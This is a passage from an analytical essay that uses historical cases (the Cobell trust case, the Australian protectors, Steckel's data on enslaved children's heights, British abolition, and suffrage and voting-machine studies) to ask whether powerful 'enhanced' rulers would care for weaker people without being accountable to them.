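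Ignorance explains part of this. Much of the land was too dry for small farms, and the reformers misunderstood how the tribes lived. But if ignorance were the only cause, some of the mistakes should have benefited the tribes, as James Mill expected of rulers with no sinister interest. These mistakes moved land towards settlers, who could vote. The reformers made a humane argument for the policy, but much of its political support came from people who wanted the land. A ruling group can therefore take its wards' property even when many of its members sincerely want to help them.

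The government kept managing much of the land that remained in trust. It leased plots for grazing, timber and oil, and collected the money for their owners. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet Nation, sued the government because it could not tell the owners how much it had collected or what had happened to the money. A judge held two cabinet secretaries in contempt in 1999 for failing to produce records.

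The parties never agreed on how much money was missing. The account holders claimed tens of billions of dollars, while a judge put the figure at about $456 million in a 2008 ruling that a higher court set aside. In 2009 the government agreed to a $3.4 billion settlement, with about $1.5 billion for account holders and most of the rest for buying back plots that inheritance had divided among many owners. Nobody has shown that officials stole most of the money, and neglect is enough to explain much of the trouble. The account holders could not move their accounts elsewhere, as customers would soon do if a bank could not tell them their balances.

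### The protectors in Australia

From the nineteenth century, Australian governments appointed officials called protectors to look after Aboriginal people. They cited real dangers, including violent settlers, opium, sexual abuse and employers who paid little or nothing. An 1897 Queensland law let officials move Aboriginal people to reserves and decide who could employ them. A 1905 law in Western Australia made the Chief Protector the legal guardian of Aboriginal children up to the age of sixteen.

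Officials took many of these children, especially those with some European ancestry, from their families and trained them as servants and labourers. *Bringing Them Home*, the 1997 report of a national inquiry, estimated that officials removed between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children between about 1910 and 1970. Critics dispute the numbers and say that some of the children needed rescuing from neglect. In a 1994 survey, adults who had grown up apart from their families were no better educated and no more likely to have a job than other Indigenous adults, and they were more likely to have been arrested. The two groups may have differed from the start, so the survey cannot prove that removal harmed them, but it shows no sign of the promised benefits.

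A. O. Neville, who ran the Western Australian system from 1915 to 1940, wanted Aboriginal people to marry into the white population until the country could "forget that there ever were any aborigines in Australia". He apparently thought this was best for Aboriginal people. Under his plan, Aboriginal mothers would lose their children so that their great-grandchildren could be white. As with the plan of Williams's aliens, any benefit would go mainly to future people whom he preferred to the living.

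Protectors in Queensland also controlled wages. Employers paid much of a worker's wage to the protector, often the local policeman, who put it into a trust account. The worker needed the protector's permission to spend it. The government took levies from these savings and used some of the money for its own purposes. Some protectors stole from the accounts. In 2019 Queensland agreed to pay A$190 million to settle a claim by more than 10,000 workers and relatives of workers.

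The scheme began partly to protect workers from dishonest employers, but it gave officials the same opportunity to cheat and left workers with nobody to complain to. Officials could order the removal of a worker who complained about them to a distant reserve.

### What slaveholders claimed

George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, took the paternalist defence of slavery to its extreme. In *Cannibals All!* (1857), he argued that society has a duty to protect the weak, cannot protect them without controlling them, and therefore has a duty to enslave them. He was willing to apply this argument to white people as well. Wikler's guardians also control people to protect them, but a humane guardian may not sell her wards or keep what they earn.

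Fitzhugh thought slaves were better off than factory workers, whose employers could dismiss them when they fell ill. He said a master supported his slaves from birth to death, out of affection and because they were his property. He claimed that enslaved children, the old and the infirm did not work, yet "have all the comforts and necessaries of life provided for them".

Masters could whip enslaved people, sell them and separate them from their children. Southern laws set some limits on cruelty, but they were hard to enforce because a Black witness could not testify against a white man in most cases.

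Fitzhugh's claim about children is useful to test. A self-interested owner and a caring one would both feed a strong field hand well, since hungry people work badly. They would differ more over feeding a four-year-old, who could not repay the cost of her food for years.

### The heights of enslaved children

Congress banned the import of slaves in 1807 but still let owners ship them along the American coast. To prevent smuggling, captains had to record the name, age, sex, height and colour of each enslaved person on board. Steckel (2004), in *Fluctuations in a Dreadful Childhood*, collected 27,580 of these lists, covering 146,168 people. The young children were shorter than children in the poorest parts of the poorest countries today, but as teenagers they grew remarkably fast.

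Schneider (2017), in *Children's growth in an adaptive framework*, compares Steckel's earlier figures for the heights of enslaved people with modern standards. At five and a half, enslaved boys were on average 3.23 standard deviations shorter than well-nourished boys are now, and enslaved girls were 2.89 shorter than well-nourished girls. Fewer than one well-nourished boy in a thousand is that short. By adulthood the gaps had shrunk to 0.81 standard deviations for men and 0.67 for women. Enslaved women averaged 158.9 centimetres, which was taller than the women whom British courts transported from rural England to Australia, who averaged 156.6.

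Enslaved children's diets improved at roughly the time they started working. Small children ate mush, corn, hominy and fat, with little protein. Many owners gave no weekly ration for a child under two, so the parents had to feed the child from their own. When children started working in the fields at about ten, they received larger rations with more meat, as well as better clothes and new shoes.

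Steckel asked whether this treatment was profitable. He estimated what it would have cost to make up the children's protein shortfall with pork, and how much more an owner could have got for a taller slave. Even if better food had halved the death rate and let children start work at eight, it would have returned only 1.2 per cent a year, compared with about 10 per cent from buying another slave. Under the most favourable assumptions he reported in *A Peculiar Population* (Steckel, 1986), better food would have returned 4.5 per cent.

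These figures give a rough idea of how much the owners cared. In ten years a dollar grows to about $1.13 at 1.2 per cent and to $2.59 at 10 per cent. An owner who spent a dollar on extra food and waited ten years for the return got back about 43 cents in present value. He would still have bought the food if the child's better health was worth at least 57 cents to him, and most owners apparently did not buy it. Ordinary parents feed their children without expecting any return, and Steckel concludes that the comparison shows how important families are in protecting children in a free society.

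He also found that growth responded to sustained changes in prices. This is consistent with owners managing an investment, but it is weaker evidence than the difference between children and workers, because even a kind owner may buy less meat when its price rises.

The economic historians Coelho and McGuire argue instead that small children caught hookworm around the slave quarters and escaped it when they left for the fields. They attribute 31 per cent of the shortfall in height to this parasite. Steckel replied that death rates hardly changed after the age of seven, so a sudden drop in disease is unlikely. Schneider thinks that both diet and disease mattered. He adds that children began to catch up at about three and a half, long before they worked in the fields, partly because they could fish, trap animals and help in the garden. If so, the children and their parents deserve some credit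 for the recovery. Owners would still bear some responsibility for any harm from hookworm, since they controlled the housing and the supply of shoes.

Researchers also disagree about whether traders shipped an unusual selection of people. Steckel and Ziebarth (2016), in *Trader Selectivity and Measured Catch-Up Growth of American Slaves*, found that any resulting bias was negligible compared with the roughly four inches of catch-up growth. Pritchett and Freudenberger (2016), in *A Peculiar Sample*, replied that Steckel and Ziebarth had misidentified some of the traders and underestimated the bias. In Schneider's reading, correcting for selection would leave the catch-up as large as before or make it larger.

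Evidence about deaths is harder to find, because few places recorded them. Steckel inferred from heights and plantation records that 300 to 350 of every 1,000 enslaved babies died within a year. McDevitt-Irwin, in *US Infant Mortality under Slavery and after Emancipation*, calls such estimates speculative and uses the ratio of boys to girls in the census instead. About 5 or 6 per cent more boys than girls are born, but boys are more likely to die as babies, and the difference between their death rates is usually 15 to 30 per cent of the overall rate. If it is 20 per cent, an overall rate of 100 per 1,000 removes about 2 points of the surplus of boys, and a rate of 300 removes about 6, which leaves roughly equal numbers of boys and girls.

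By this method, infant mortality in the Black population was about 300 per 1,000 between 1850 and 1860, compared with probably less than 100 among white people. After emancipation it fell to about 200, while the white rate hardly changed. The method relies on a relationship measured mainly in Europe, but its result agrees with Steckel's figure, which is based on quite different evidence. The fall after emancipation makes it hard to blame the deaths on the poor medicine of the time. Steckel's *A Dreadful Childhood* (1985) points to causes that owners could have changed, including heavy work during pregnancy and starchy food soon after birth.

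Very poor families who care about their children sometimes still feed the wage earner first because everyone depends on those wages, but planters who could afford to buy more slaves were not in that position. Some owners advised against giving meat to small children and may have thought it was bad for them, which may explain part of the diet. It does not explain why mothers went back to the fields about a month after giving birth, or why those on large plantations could nurse their babies only two or three times during the working day.

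The pattern across thousands of plantations is what one would expect if owners protected people roughly in proportion to what those people could earn, though individual masters may have been fond of the children they owned. Fitzhugh was partly right that property gave masters a reason to look after their slaves, but that reason was weakest for babies and small children, who needed care most.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

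James Mill's theory of government does not predict Britain's turn against slavery. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and freed the slaves in most British colonies from 1833, and Britain spent sixty years trying to stop other countries from trading slaves.

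Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease. They consider it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. Norway, the most generous foreign aid donor in their figures, gave an average of 1 per cent of its national income from 1975 to 1996. Under the earlier assumptions about abundance, the enhanced could support the unenhanced for a little less than that.

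Most of the 1.8 per cent was income that Britain gave up. The naval patrols, diplomacy and courts cost only 0.05 per cent, and compensation to slaveholders 0.09 per cent. The loss of the slave trade itself and of exports to the West Indies accounted for much more, but those figures depend on guesses about how much Britain would have earned if it had carried on. For people under a powerful ruler, the sacrifice that matters most may be the ruler giving up profit from their suffering, even if that seems less generous than giving money away.

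Many Britons knew that ending the slave trade would cost them money. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield asked Parliament to abolish it although they expected to lose sales in Africa. The economists Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied how members of Parliament voted on the naval patrols, which at their peak used over 14 per cent of the fleet. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), they found that moral conviction explained support for the patrols better than anything else did. The historian Robin Blackburn is more sceptical. In *Gunboat Abolitionism*, he says that by 1807 Parliament expected the United States to end slave imports and did not want the Americans to get the moral credit. That might help to explain the 1807 vote, but it hardly explains why Britain bore the expense for sixty years.

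The navy freed about 150,000 people, but slavers still took an average of 525,000 across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850. Gwee and Tan think the patrols reduced the trade only modestly. The trade fell most after Brazil banned slave imports in 1850, which it did partly because Britain had begun seizing Brazilian ships.

Kaufmann and Pape do not think that equal concern for Africans was the antislavery movement's main motive. Its strongest supporters were Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as part of a general corruption that included the aristocracy and the established church, and feared that God would punish England for it. They regarded Africans as fellow children of God, but had little respect for African cultures and wanted to turn freed slaves into pious Christians and docile workers. A powerful group may therefore stop abusing outsiders largely because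 it cares about its own virtue. Enhanced rulers might do the same for the unenhanced, but this motive would be more likely to end abuses that embarrassed the rulers than to give the unenhanced what they wanted.

The campaign also needed political pressure. Petitions sent to Parliament in 1791 and 1792 carried about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of adult men. Committed abolitionists never had a majority, but governments found it useful to satisfy them, and after 1832 the abolitionists often held the balance between the parties. None of this pressure came from the Africans on the ships. If enhanced people disagreed and had to compete for power, some might likewise take up the cause of the unenhanced, but a guardian with no rivals would face no such pressure.

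### Colonial rule and later income

Colonial rule could have benefited people whatever the rulers wanted. Europeans may have stayed longest in places that were going to prosper anyway, so comparing rich and poor colonies would not show whether it did. Feyrer and Sacerdote (2009), in *Colonialism and Modern Income*, studied islands in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans, where the wind affected when sailing ships arrived and how easily Europeans could keep control. Since the wind should have little direct effect on income today, they could use it to isolate the effect of colonial rule.

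Feyrer and Sacerdote found that islands that spent longer as European colonies are richer now. In the 2006 version of their study, they reported that years of colonial rule after 1700 did more for modern income than earlier years did. They suggest that relations between rulers and colonies had changed by then. Differences in the islands' history of democratic institutions did not predict income, which counts against the view that self-rule always makes people richer.

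This is good evidence against the view that foreign rule always leaves a place poorer. It is much weaker evidence about whether the rulers acted in the interests of the ruled. Jakiela (2026), in *Colonialism*, notes that sugar plantations dominated the earliest colonies, particularly in the Caribbean. On many of those islands, the original inhabitants died or lost their land, and planters replaced them with enslaved Africans. High incomes today do not benefit the inhabitants who did not survive, or compensate the enslaved people who died cutting cane.

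The study also compares longer colonial rule with shorter rule, so it cannot show how the islands would have fared if they had traded with Europe and governed themselves. Longer rule may have brought schools and courts, or stronger ties to a rich country that still buys the island's exports and sends tourists. The same rule could have different effects in India or the Congo, which are much larger than the islands. A selfish ruler who built a harbour to export sugar may also have raised incomes two centuries later by accident. The harbour would then be a benefit of colonial rule, but it would not be evidence of whether enhanced rulers would care for the unenhanced.

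### From these rulers to enhanced ones

A set of cases chosen for their cruelty cannot show that guardians are usually cruel. Historians write more about Leopold than about dull governors who did little harm, so nobody can work out how often guardianship fails by counting the famous disasters. This is a strong objection to any precise estimate. It weakens the evidence from the United States and Australia less, because guardianship over Indigenous people there was ordinary national policy for generations and many well-regarded people supported it.

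The earlier example of guardianship also required a record of guardians caring in more than two-thirds of cases. If the Congo, Company rule in India, allotment, the Australian protectors and American slavery all count as failures, meeting that standard would take more than ten comparable successes. There may be that many, but nobody has listed them. The favourable evidence is selected too. Kaufmann and Pape chose Britain's campaign because it was the most extreme example of a costly moral policy, and they say it is the only one that clearly qualifies.

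Another objection is that these rulers were not superior. They had better weapons, more money and larger organisations, and mistook these for better minds. This objection weakens the inference from these rulers to enhanced ones where the harm came from ignorance. An enhanced Senator Dawes might have known that 160 acres of dry land would not support a family, and an enhanced Neville might have understood what a child loses when she is taken from her mother. The objection applies much less to the withheld wages and the rubber quotas, because the people responsible could already see that they were hurting others.

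If the rulers really were superior, the people they ruled could be worse off. Cobell could challenge the government because she understood accounts as well as its officials did. Critics of slavery could point to Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from it and wrote better than most of its defenders. Unenhanced people might be unable to check their rulers' accounts, and the rulers would be right to think them less able. That would not make their suffering matter less, but fewer of them could discredit anyone who claimed it did.

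Whether it is fair to judge sincere guardians by Leopold depends on what we already know about them. If we somehow knew that an enhanced ruler was benevolent, we could learn almost nothing about her from his record, and we should look instead at Mill and the church people who supported allotment. If we had only her word, Leopold would be highly relevant. Suppose that half of all would-be rulers care about their subjects, and that all of those who care say they do, as do nine tenths of those who don't. Hearing a ruler say she cares should then raise our confidence that she does only from 50 to about 53 per cent.

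Another difference is the rulers' racism. But some of it was probably what Bentham called interest-begotten prejudice, meaning prejudice that grows out of self-interest, and enhanced rulers could also develop this kind of prejudice if they wanted something the unenhanced had.

What enhanced rulers would want therefore matters. Leopold and the planters needed other people's labour, while greatly enhanced rulers might have machines, or one another, to do the work. That would remove the motive for slavery, but also the planters' reason for feeding field hands well. The American settlers mostly wanted land and had little use for the people living on it. If enhanced rulers also wanted land more than labour, allotment would be a closer precedent than the plantation.

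## What changed when the ruled gained power over their rulers

A ruler who already served his subjects as well as he could would have little reason to change his policies when they gained the power to dismiss him, but one who had neglected them would have a strong reason to. This suggests that researchers can test guardians without relying on what they say about themselves. They can compare how a government treated a group before and after the group gained power over it, and check what happened in the same years to similar people whose power did not change.

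A change of policy after a group wins the vote does not prove that its rulers had neglected it, since voters sometimes demand things that harm them. Infant deaths are better evidence than budgets, because almost everyone agrees that survival is in a baby's interests. Groups also often win the vote when they are already growing richer, better organised or more respected, and any of these could improve their treatment. The most useful studies therefore look at people who gained power at a time that had little to do with how well they were already doing.

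### Women's votes and children's lives

If James Mill was right that fathers and husbands shared women's interests, giving women the vote should have made little difference to how many children died, because keeping their own children alive was presumably the interest men and women shared most fully.

American states gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920, when the Nineteenth Amendment extended it to the rest. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2008) used these differences in timing to estimate the vote's effects. Legislators changed how they voted almost at once, and public health spending rose sharply. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, cites Miller's estimates that states' health-related spending rose by 36 per cent within a year of women's suffrage and by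 81 per cent after five years. The money helped pay for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent, or about 20,000 fewer child deaths a year nationwide.

The main weakness is that many states chose when to let women vote. A state with a strong women's movement might have cleaned up its milk and water anyway. Miller checked for this in a 2006 draft, *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History*. Child mortality did not start to fall faster just before suffrage, and the vote seemed to have the same effect in states where the amendment imposed it. These checks make the result more believable, but they cannot rule out some other change that came to each state at the same time as the vote.

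This could have happened even if fathers cared about their children. They may have known less than their wives about what made babies ill, or thought that hygiene was not the government's business. But ignorance alone does not explain the timing, because women's organisations had lobbied politicians about child health for years before most women could vote.

The Sheppard-Towner Act of 1921 gave the federal Children's Bureau over a million dollars a year for work on the health of mothers and babies. Congress passed it just after the Nineteenth Amendment, before anyone knew how women would vote. The historian J. Stanley Lemons thought the main force behind it was "fear of being punished at the polls". Women did not vote as a bloc, and Congress let the programme end in 1929, though legislators surely knew at least as much about babies' health as they had in 1921. Fading fear was not the only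 reason, because doctors had also lobbied against the programme.

### The end of literacy tests

For much of the twentieth century, several southern states made people pass a literacy test before they could register to vote. Formally, the test set a threshold of competence much like the ones Wikler discusses, but white officials used it to keep Black people from voting. A registrar could ask a Black teacher to explain an obscure clause of the state constitution and fail her whatever she said, then register a white man who could barely read.

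The Voting Rights Act of 1965 removed literacy tests for voters in seven of the eleven southern states. According to a 2012 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, fewer than 8 per cent of Black adults in Mississippi were registered to vote just before the act, and by 1967 more than half of Black adults were registered in every southern state.

In *Valuing the Vote* (2014), Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington studied how state aid to counties changed after the Voting Rights Act of 1965 ended literacy tests for voters. In states that had used the tests, they compared the change in counties with many Black residents to the change in counties with few. They then subtracted the same difference for states that had not used the tests, to remove the effect of anything that helped heavily Black counties equally in both sets of states, such as a new federal programme against poverty.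 Over twenty years, turnout and state aid both grew more in heavily Black counties where the tests had ended. In the working paper, they estimated that a 10 per cent rise in turnout brought roughly a 10 per cent rise in state aid.

County totals don't show how much of the money white officials spent on white neighbourhoods rather than on Black residents. The comparison also covers few states, so the result could be misleading if the seven differed from the others after 1965 in another way, perhaps in how fast they desegregated their schools.

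Nearly all southern legislators were still white for years after the act, so the election of Black legislators cannot explain much of the early change. White politicians who had known for decades that Black schools were short of money seem to have given those schools more once Black parents could vote.

### Voting machines in Brazil

Prejudice kept women and Black southerners from voting, and many of them were better educated than the men who excluded them. Unlike them, the unenhanced would actually be less able than their rulers. A change in how Brazilians voted is a closer parallel, because it gave power to people with less education than those who had been deciding for them.

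In 1991, 23 per cent of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note. Until the mid-1990s, voters had to write a candidate's name or five-digit number on a paper ballot that had only written instructions and no list of names. In 1998, a voter in the state of São Paulo chose from 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. About a quarter of the votes were blank or did not match any candidate, so officials threw them out.

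The electoral authority then introduced a machine with a keypad like a telephone's. When a voter typed a candidate's number, the machine showed the candidate's photograph, or a warning if the number was wrong. The authority mainly wanted to count votes faster, and the machine's chief designer later called the fall in spoiled votes a surprise. No popular movement had demanded the change, so the rich are unlikely to have become more sympathetic to the poor at the same time.

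There were not enough machines for everyone in 1998, so in most states only towns with more than 40,500 registered voters used them. Towns just above and just below this line were otherwise much alike. Fujiwara found that the share of votes that counted jumped from about 78 per cent just below the line to about 90 per cent just above it. There was no such jump in 1994, when all the towns used paper, or in 2002, when they all used machines. The gain was about 15 percentage points in towns with high illiteracy and 9 in the others. The machines did not change how many people voted.

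To learn whether this changed policy, Fujiwara compared states. In a state where 80 per cent of voters lived in towns above the line, those voters switched to machines in 1998 and the other 20 per cent switched in 2002. In a state with 20 per cent above the line, the shares were reversed. If the machines raised health spending, the first state should have pulled ahead after the 1998 election and the second should have caught up after 2002, and this is roughly what happened. Health budgets set by town governments, which held their elections in other years, did not follow the pattern.

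A complete switch to electronic voting machines raised the share of a state's budget that went to health care by 3.4 percentage points over eight years, from an average of about 10 per cent. Poorer Brazilians depended on public clinics, while about a quarter of the population, mostly the better off, had access to private care. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share of babies born with low birth weight fell by about half a percentage point, from an average of 7.7 per cent. Fujiwara found no such improvement among more educated mothers. Less educated mothers also seem to have seen a doctor or nurse more often during pregnancy, though that estimate is less precise.

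The results for spending and health rest on only 27 states. Total spending did not clearly rise, so the money came from other parts of the budget, mostly a category called administration and planning. The spending cut there might have been waste, or it might have included projects that people missed. Besides helping people who read badly, the machines made it harder to add false votes during the count, as *Free or fair elections?*, a later study of the same change, points out. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from honest counting, although that too gives voters more power over politicians.

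Fujiwara could not tell whether sitting politicians changed their behaviour or voters replaced them with people who cared more about clinics. Who holds office may well matter. Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues (2020), in *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality*, studied 3,167 Brazilian municipalities and found that deaths among children under five declined where voters elected a female mayor. But places that elect women may differ in other ways, and the study concerns who governs rather than who votes.

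Babies did better when the votes of farm workers who could not read counted, even though an educated politician in São Paulo probably knew more about medicine and budgets than such a worker. A farm worker could know that she needed a clinic without knowing how to run one. But the gap between her and the politician is much smaller than the one Wikler imagined, and schooling could close most of it. People who understood almost nothing of what their rulers did might not be able to tell which ruler had helped them.

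### Princes who could lose their thrones

Rulers can be held accountable without a vote. The subjects of an Indian prince could not dismiss him, but after 1858 the British could, and they claimed the right to do so if he governed badly. By 1911 princes ruled about 45 per cent of the area of British India and 23 per cent of its people. The British controlled the princes' foreign policy and left most domestic matters to them.

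The British had taken the better land in India, which makes direct British rule look good for farming in a simple comparison. Their districts got about 1,500 millimetres of rain a year, and the princes' about 1,080. *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (Iyer, 2010) corrects for this by using a policy of the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie. Between 1848 and 1856 he refused to recognise adopted heirs and tried to annex any state whose ruler died without a natural one. Whether a prince died without a natural heir in those years should affect how many schools his villages had in the 1980s only through British rule.

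Iyer used these deaths to estimate that direct rule left fewer villages with basic services in 1981 and 1991. The share with a middle school was about 9 percentage points lower than it would have been under a prince, and the share with a road was about 20 points lower. The deaths of childless rulers after 1858, when the British had stopped annexing states, made no such difference.

Iyer's preferred explanation is that princes had better incentives because the British could depose them. Between 1858 and 1947 the British deposed a ruler in 21 of the 71 states in the study. A British official who performed badly could usually expect only a transfer to another district. The places where the British had deposed a prince later had no more schools or roads than the places they ruled directly. Landlords who collected taxes in British territory were also indirect rulers, but they could lose their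 position only by failing to pay the government its share. Villages in their districts later had fewer services than those in other British districts.

This fits the view that rulers neglect people when they go unpunished, but does not establish it. Dalhousie's policy applied to only eight states, and he annexed only four. Every remaining prince lived under the threat of removal, so there were no unthreatened princes to compare them with. Princes also stayed much longer than British officials. A typical state had four or five rulers between 1858 and 1947, while British India had 24 governors-general, and in 1936 two thirds of British district officers had held their posts for less than a year. A ruler who expects to stay has a selfish reason to invest, as in Olson's model of the stationary bandit. A prince might also have known his state better.

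The British were odd judges of a prince's misrule, since no Indian could remove them from power. They cared about a prince's subjects partly because they wanted to avoid unrest. Still, a prince who provoked widespread protest risked losing his throne, so ordinary people had some influence over him that they lacked over a British official.

Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, repeated the comparison with newer census figures and found that the gap in services had closed by 2001 and was still closed in 2011. They credit programmes that independent India aimed at places with the fewest schools, clinics and roads. The governments that ran those programmes needed votes in both kinds of district, but people in both had gained the vote at the same time, so the comparison can't show what effect the vote had. They also report that other researchers disagree about which areas did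 better overall. One study found faster growth in the princes' former territory, while others found more private investment and less inequality between castes in areas that the British had ruled directly.

### Famine and the vote

The economist Amartya Sen was nine when famine struck Bengal in 1943 and killed between two and three million people. He later claimed that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. He reasoned that governments facing elections and a critical press have a strong reason to prevent famine, and that they also learn from a free press where people are starving.

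Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bengal had only slightly less food in 1943 than its average over the previous five years, and more than in 1941, when there was no famine. War spending had pushed up the price of rice far faster than the wages of farm labourers, who could no longer afford to eat. Other historians think the shortage of rice was much worse than the official figures suggested. They mostly agree that the government could have saved many lives by bringing in grain, and that the war cabinet in London sent far less than its officials in India requested.

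The same cabinet rationed food in Britain, where workers could vote and poor people ate better during the war than before it. Bengal's labourers had no vote in British elections, and most of the poor there could not vote for Bengal's elected provincial government either. Censorship suppressed news of the famine until August 1943, when *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, printed photographs of people dying in the streets. Large-scale relief began that autumn.

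Critics of Amartya Sen's claim that famines do not occur in functioning democracies point to deaths from hunger under elected governments in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967, in Malawi in 2002 and in Niger in 2005. Sen's defenders reply that these disasters were too small to count as famines or that the democracies did not function properly. The second reply risks making the claim true by definition, if a famine is itself the proof that a democracy was not functioning. Autocracies can also prevent famine, as Kenya's one-party government did during the drought of 1984.

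Elections protect only the people who can vote in them. Britain was a democracy during the Bengal famine of 1943, but Bengalis could not vote in British elections. In August 2025 a UN-backed panel of experts confirmed a famine in Gaza, a finding that Israel's government rejected. Israel holds competitive elections, but Palestinians in Gaza could not vote in them. Even a flourishing democracy among the enhanced would not necessarily make the unenhanced any safer.

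Sen's own work shows the most serious limit on his claim. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze compared India with China, where a famine between 1958 and 1961 had killed perhaps 30 million people. Outside the famine years, China did much more than India to provide basic health care and food. Drèze and Sen estimated that India would have had nearly four million fewer deaths a year if its death rate had been as low as China's. A famine is easy to photograph and to blame on a minister, but governments seldom lose elections because children die of diarrhoea in ordinary years.

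### Singapore and other benevolent autocrats

China's record suggests that rulers who can't be voted out sometimes do a great deal for their people. Singapore is the best example. Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister from 1959 to 1990, was a guardian by his own account. "We decide what is right. Never mind what the people think," he said in 1987. Few democracies have done as much for their citizens in thirty years as his government did. Income per person rose from about $430 a year in 1960 to about $12,000 in 1990, unadjusted for inflation, and infant mortality fell from about 35 per 1,000 births to about 7. The government also built good public housing and helped most families buy it.

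Lee's party jailed some opponents without trial, bankrupted others with defamation suits, and kept the newspapers obedient. But it held regular elections and counted the votes honestly. In 1984 the government gave the children of mothers with degrees priority in school admissions, and offered poor women with little education a cash grant if they agreed to sterilisation after one or two children. Lee believed that educated women were having too few babies and that this would lower the nation's intelligence. In that December's election the party's share of the vote fell by about 13 percentage points, and in 1985 the government dropped the school scheme.

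Something similar happened after 2011, when the party won only 60 per cent of the vote, its lowest share since independence. It slowed immigration, built more flats and spent more on health care. In May 2025 it won about 66 per cent of the vote and 87 of the 97 seats. Singapore's leaders have never lost power, but they have behaved as though they could. They also needed foreign investors and skilled workers, who could go elsewhere. Their success is good evidence that a clever and fairly honest elite can serve people well under weak accountability, but weaker evidence of what such an elite would do with no accountability at all.

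In *Benevolent Autocrats* (2011), the American economist William Easterly argued that people give autocrats too much credit for growth because they notice the successes and forget how many other autocrats failed. Suppose that 80 of 100 poor countries are autocracies and that one country in ten grows very fast, whatever its government. Eight of the ten fast growers will then be autocracies, so autocracy will seem to cause fast growth, even though an autocracy has the same one in ten chance as any other country. Easterly also pointed out that growth rates vary more among autocracies than among democracies, so autocracies will have many of the best growth records and many of the worst.

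The change in economic growth after a ruler dies is a better measure of his influence. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of such deaths does not depend on the economy. Growth often changed sharply after an autocrat died, for better or for worse, but not after a democratic leader died. Individual autocrats therefore seem to matter a great deal, so Lee may really have made a difference, as his admirers believe. But anyone who chose autocracy before knowing who would rule would be gambling. Easterly and Steven Pennings later found that average growth during a leader's time in office is a poor guide to what that leader contributed, so it is hard to identify the good autocrats even in hindsight.

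Democracy probably helps economic growth on average, though economists dispute how much. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and estimated that 25 years after a country becomes a democracy, its income per person is about 20 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. Countries often become democracies during an economic crisis and would have recovered anyway, so the study compared them with autocracies whose incomes had fallen similarly. When Kosuke Imai and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2023 with a different method, they found a clear loss when democracies collapsed but little sign of a gain when countries became democracies. Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin argued in 2004 that democracies and autocracies hardly differ in the policies they choose.

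Autocrats can also falsify the figures. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared official growth in 184 countries with satellite measurements of changes in their night-time light. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martínez concluded that autocracies may overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35 per cent, so that real growth of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent. Light is an imperfect measure, since an economy that shifts from factories to offices can grow without getting brighter, and Martínez had to rule out many such explanations. The long lives of Singapore's people and its trade with other countries confirm its success without relying on doubtful statistics. But a guardian who controlled all the information about the unenhanced could easily make her rule look better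 than it was.

### Telling ignorance from indifference

A vote can improve a ruler's behaviour by informing her or by giving her a reason to act. Suppose a clinic would be worth 100 to a ruler's subjects and would cost her 40. One ruler values their good as much as her own but thinks the clinic is worth only 30 to them, so she does not build it. Another knows that it is worth 100 but gives their good a quarter of the weight of her own, so she values it at 25 and does not build it either. An accurate survey would change the first ruler's decision but not the second's. Either ruler would build the clinic if she would otherwise lose votes that she valued at 20.

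Enhanced rulers might be able to find out what the unenhanced lacked without elections, so it matters whether power over rulers helped people by informing the rulers or by motivating them. Motive seems to have mattered most in the American cases, where legislators already knew about the needs they were neglecting. In Brazil, politicians could learn very little about prenatal care from a ballot with a candidate's number on it. In famines, both information and motive matter. During China's famine, local officials were so afraid to report bad harvests that the government at one point believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess (2002) found that Indian states gave more help after crop failures where more people read newspapers and where more people voted.

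In an experiment in China, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu (2016) kept the information officials received the same and changed only their motive to respond. They sent requests for help to 2,103 county governments, each describing the same hardship and asking how to get public assistance. About a third of the counties replied to the plain request. The share rose by 8 to 10 percentage points when the writer threatened to organise a protest or complain to higher officials. Claiming to be a loyal member of the Communist Party made no clear difference. The study measured replies, not money, and many officials answered without any threat. But the officials who answered only under threat needed no more information about the writer's hardship to do so.

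Information alone can help when rulers already have a reason to use it. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent the results to half of the members of the state's lower house. Legislators who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wished. However, they faced an election within months and could use the results to please people who had the power to dismiss them. Nobody knows whether a guardian who faced no election would have read the results.

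The people who gained power in these cases usually had help from someone stronger than their rulers. The federal government sent officials to register Black voters in Mississippi, the British had power over the princes, and Brazil's electoral court could overrule a local politician who disliked the new voting machines. If the enhanced were the strongest group in the world, the unenhanced would have no one stronger than their rulers to help them.

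## Guardians of children, disabled adults and animals, and the checks on them

The guardians of small children, some disabled adults and most domestic animals are a better guide than colonial governors to how people behave when the gap in ability is real. Those in their care would soon come to harm if they had to manage alone in a world that competent adults have built, whereas colonial governors mostly imagined that they were abler than the people they ruled.

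### Parents and children

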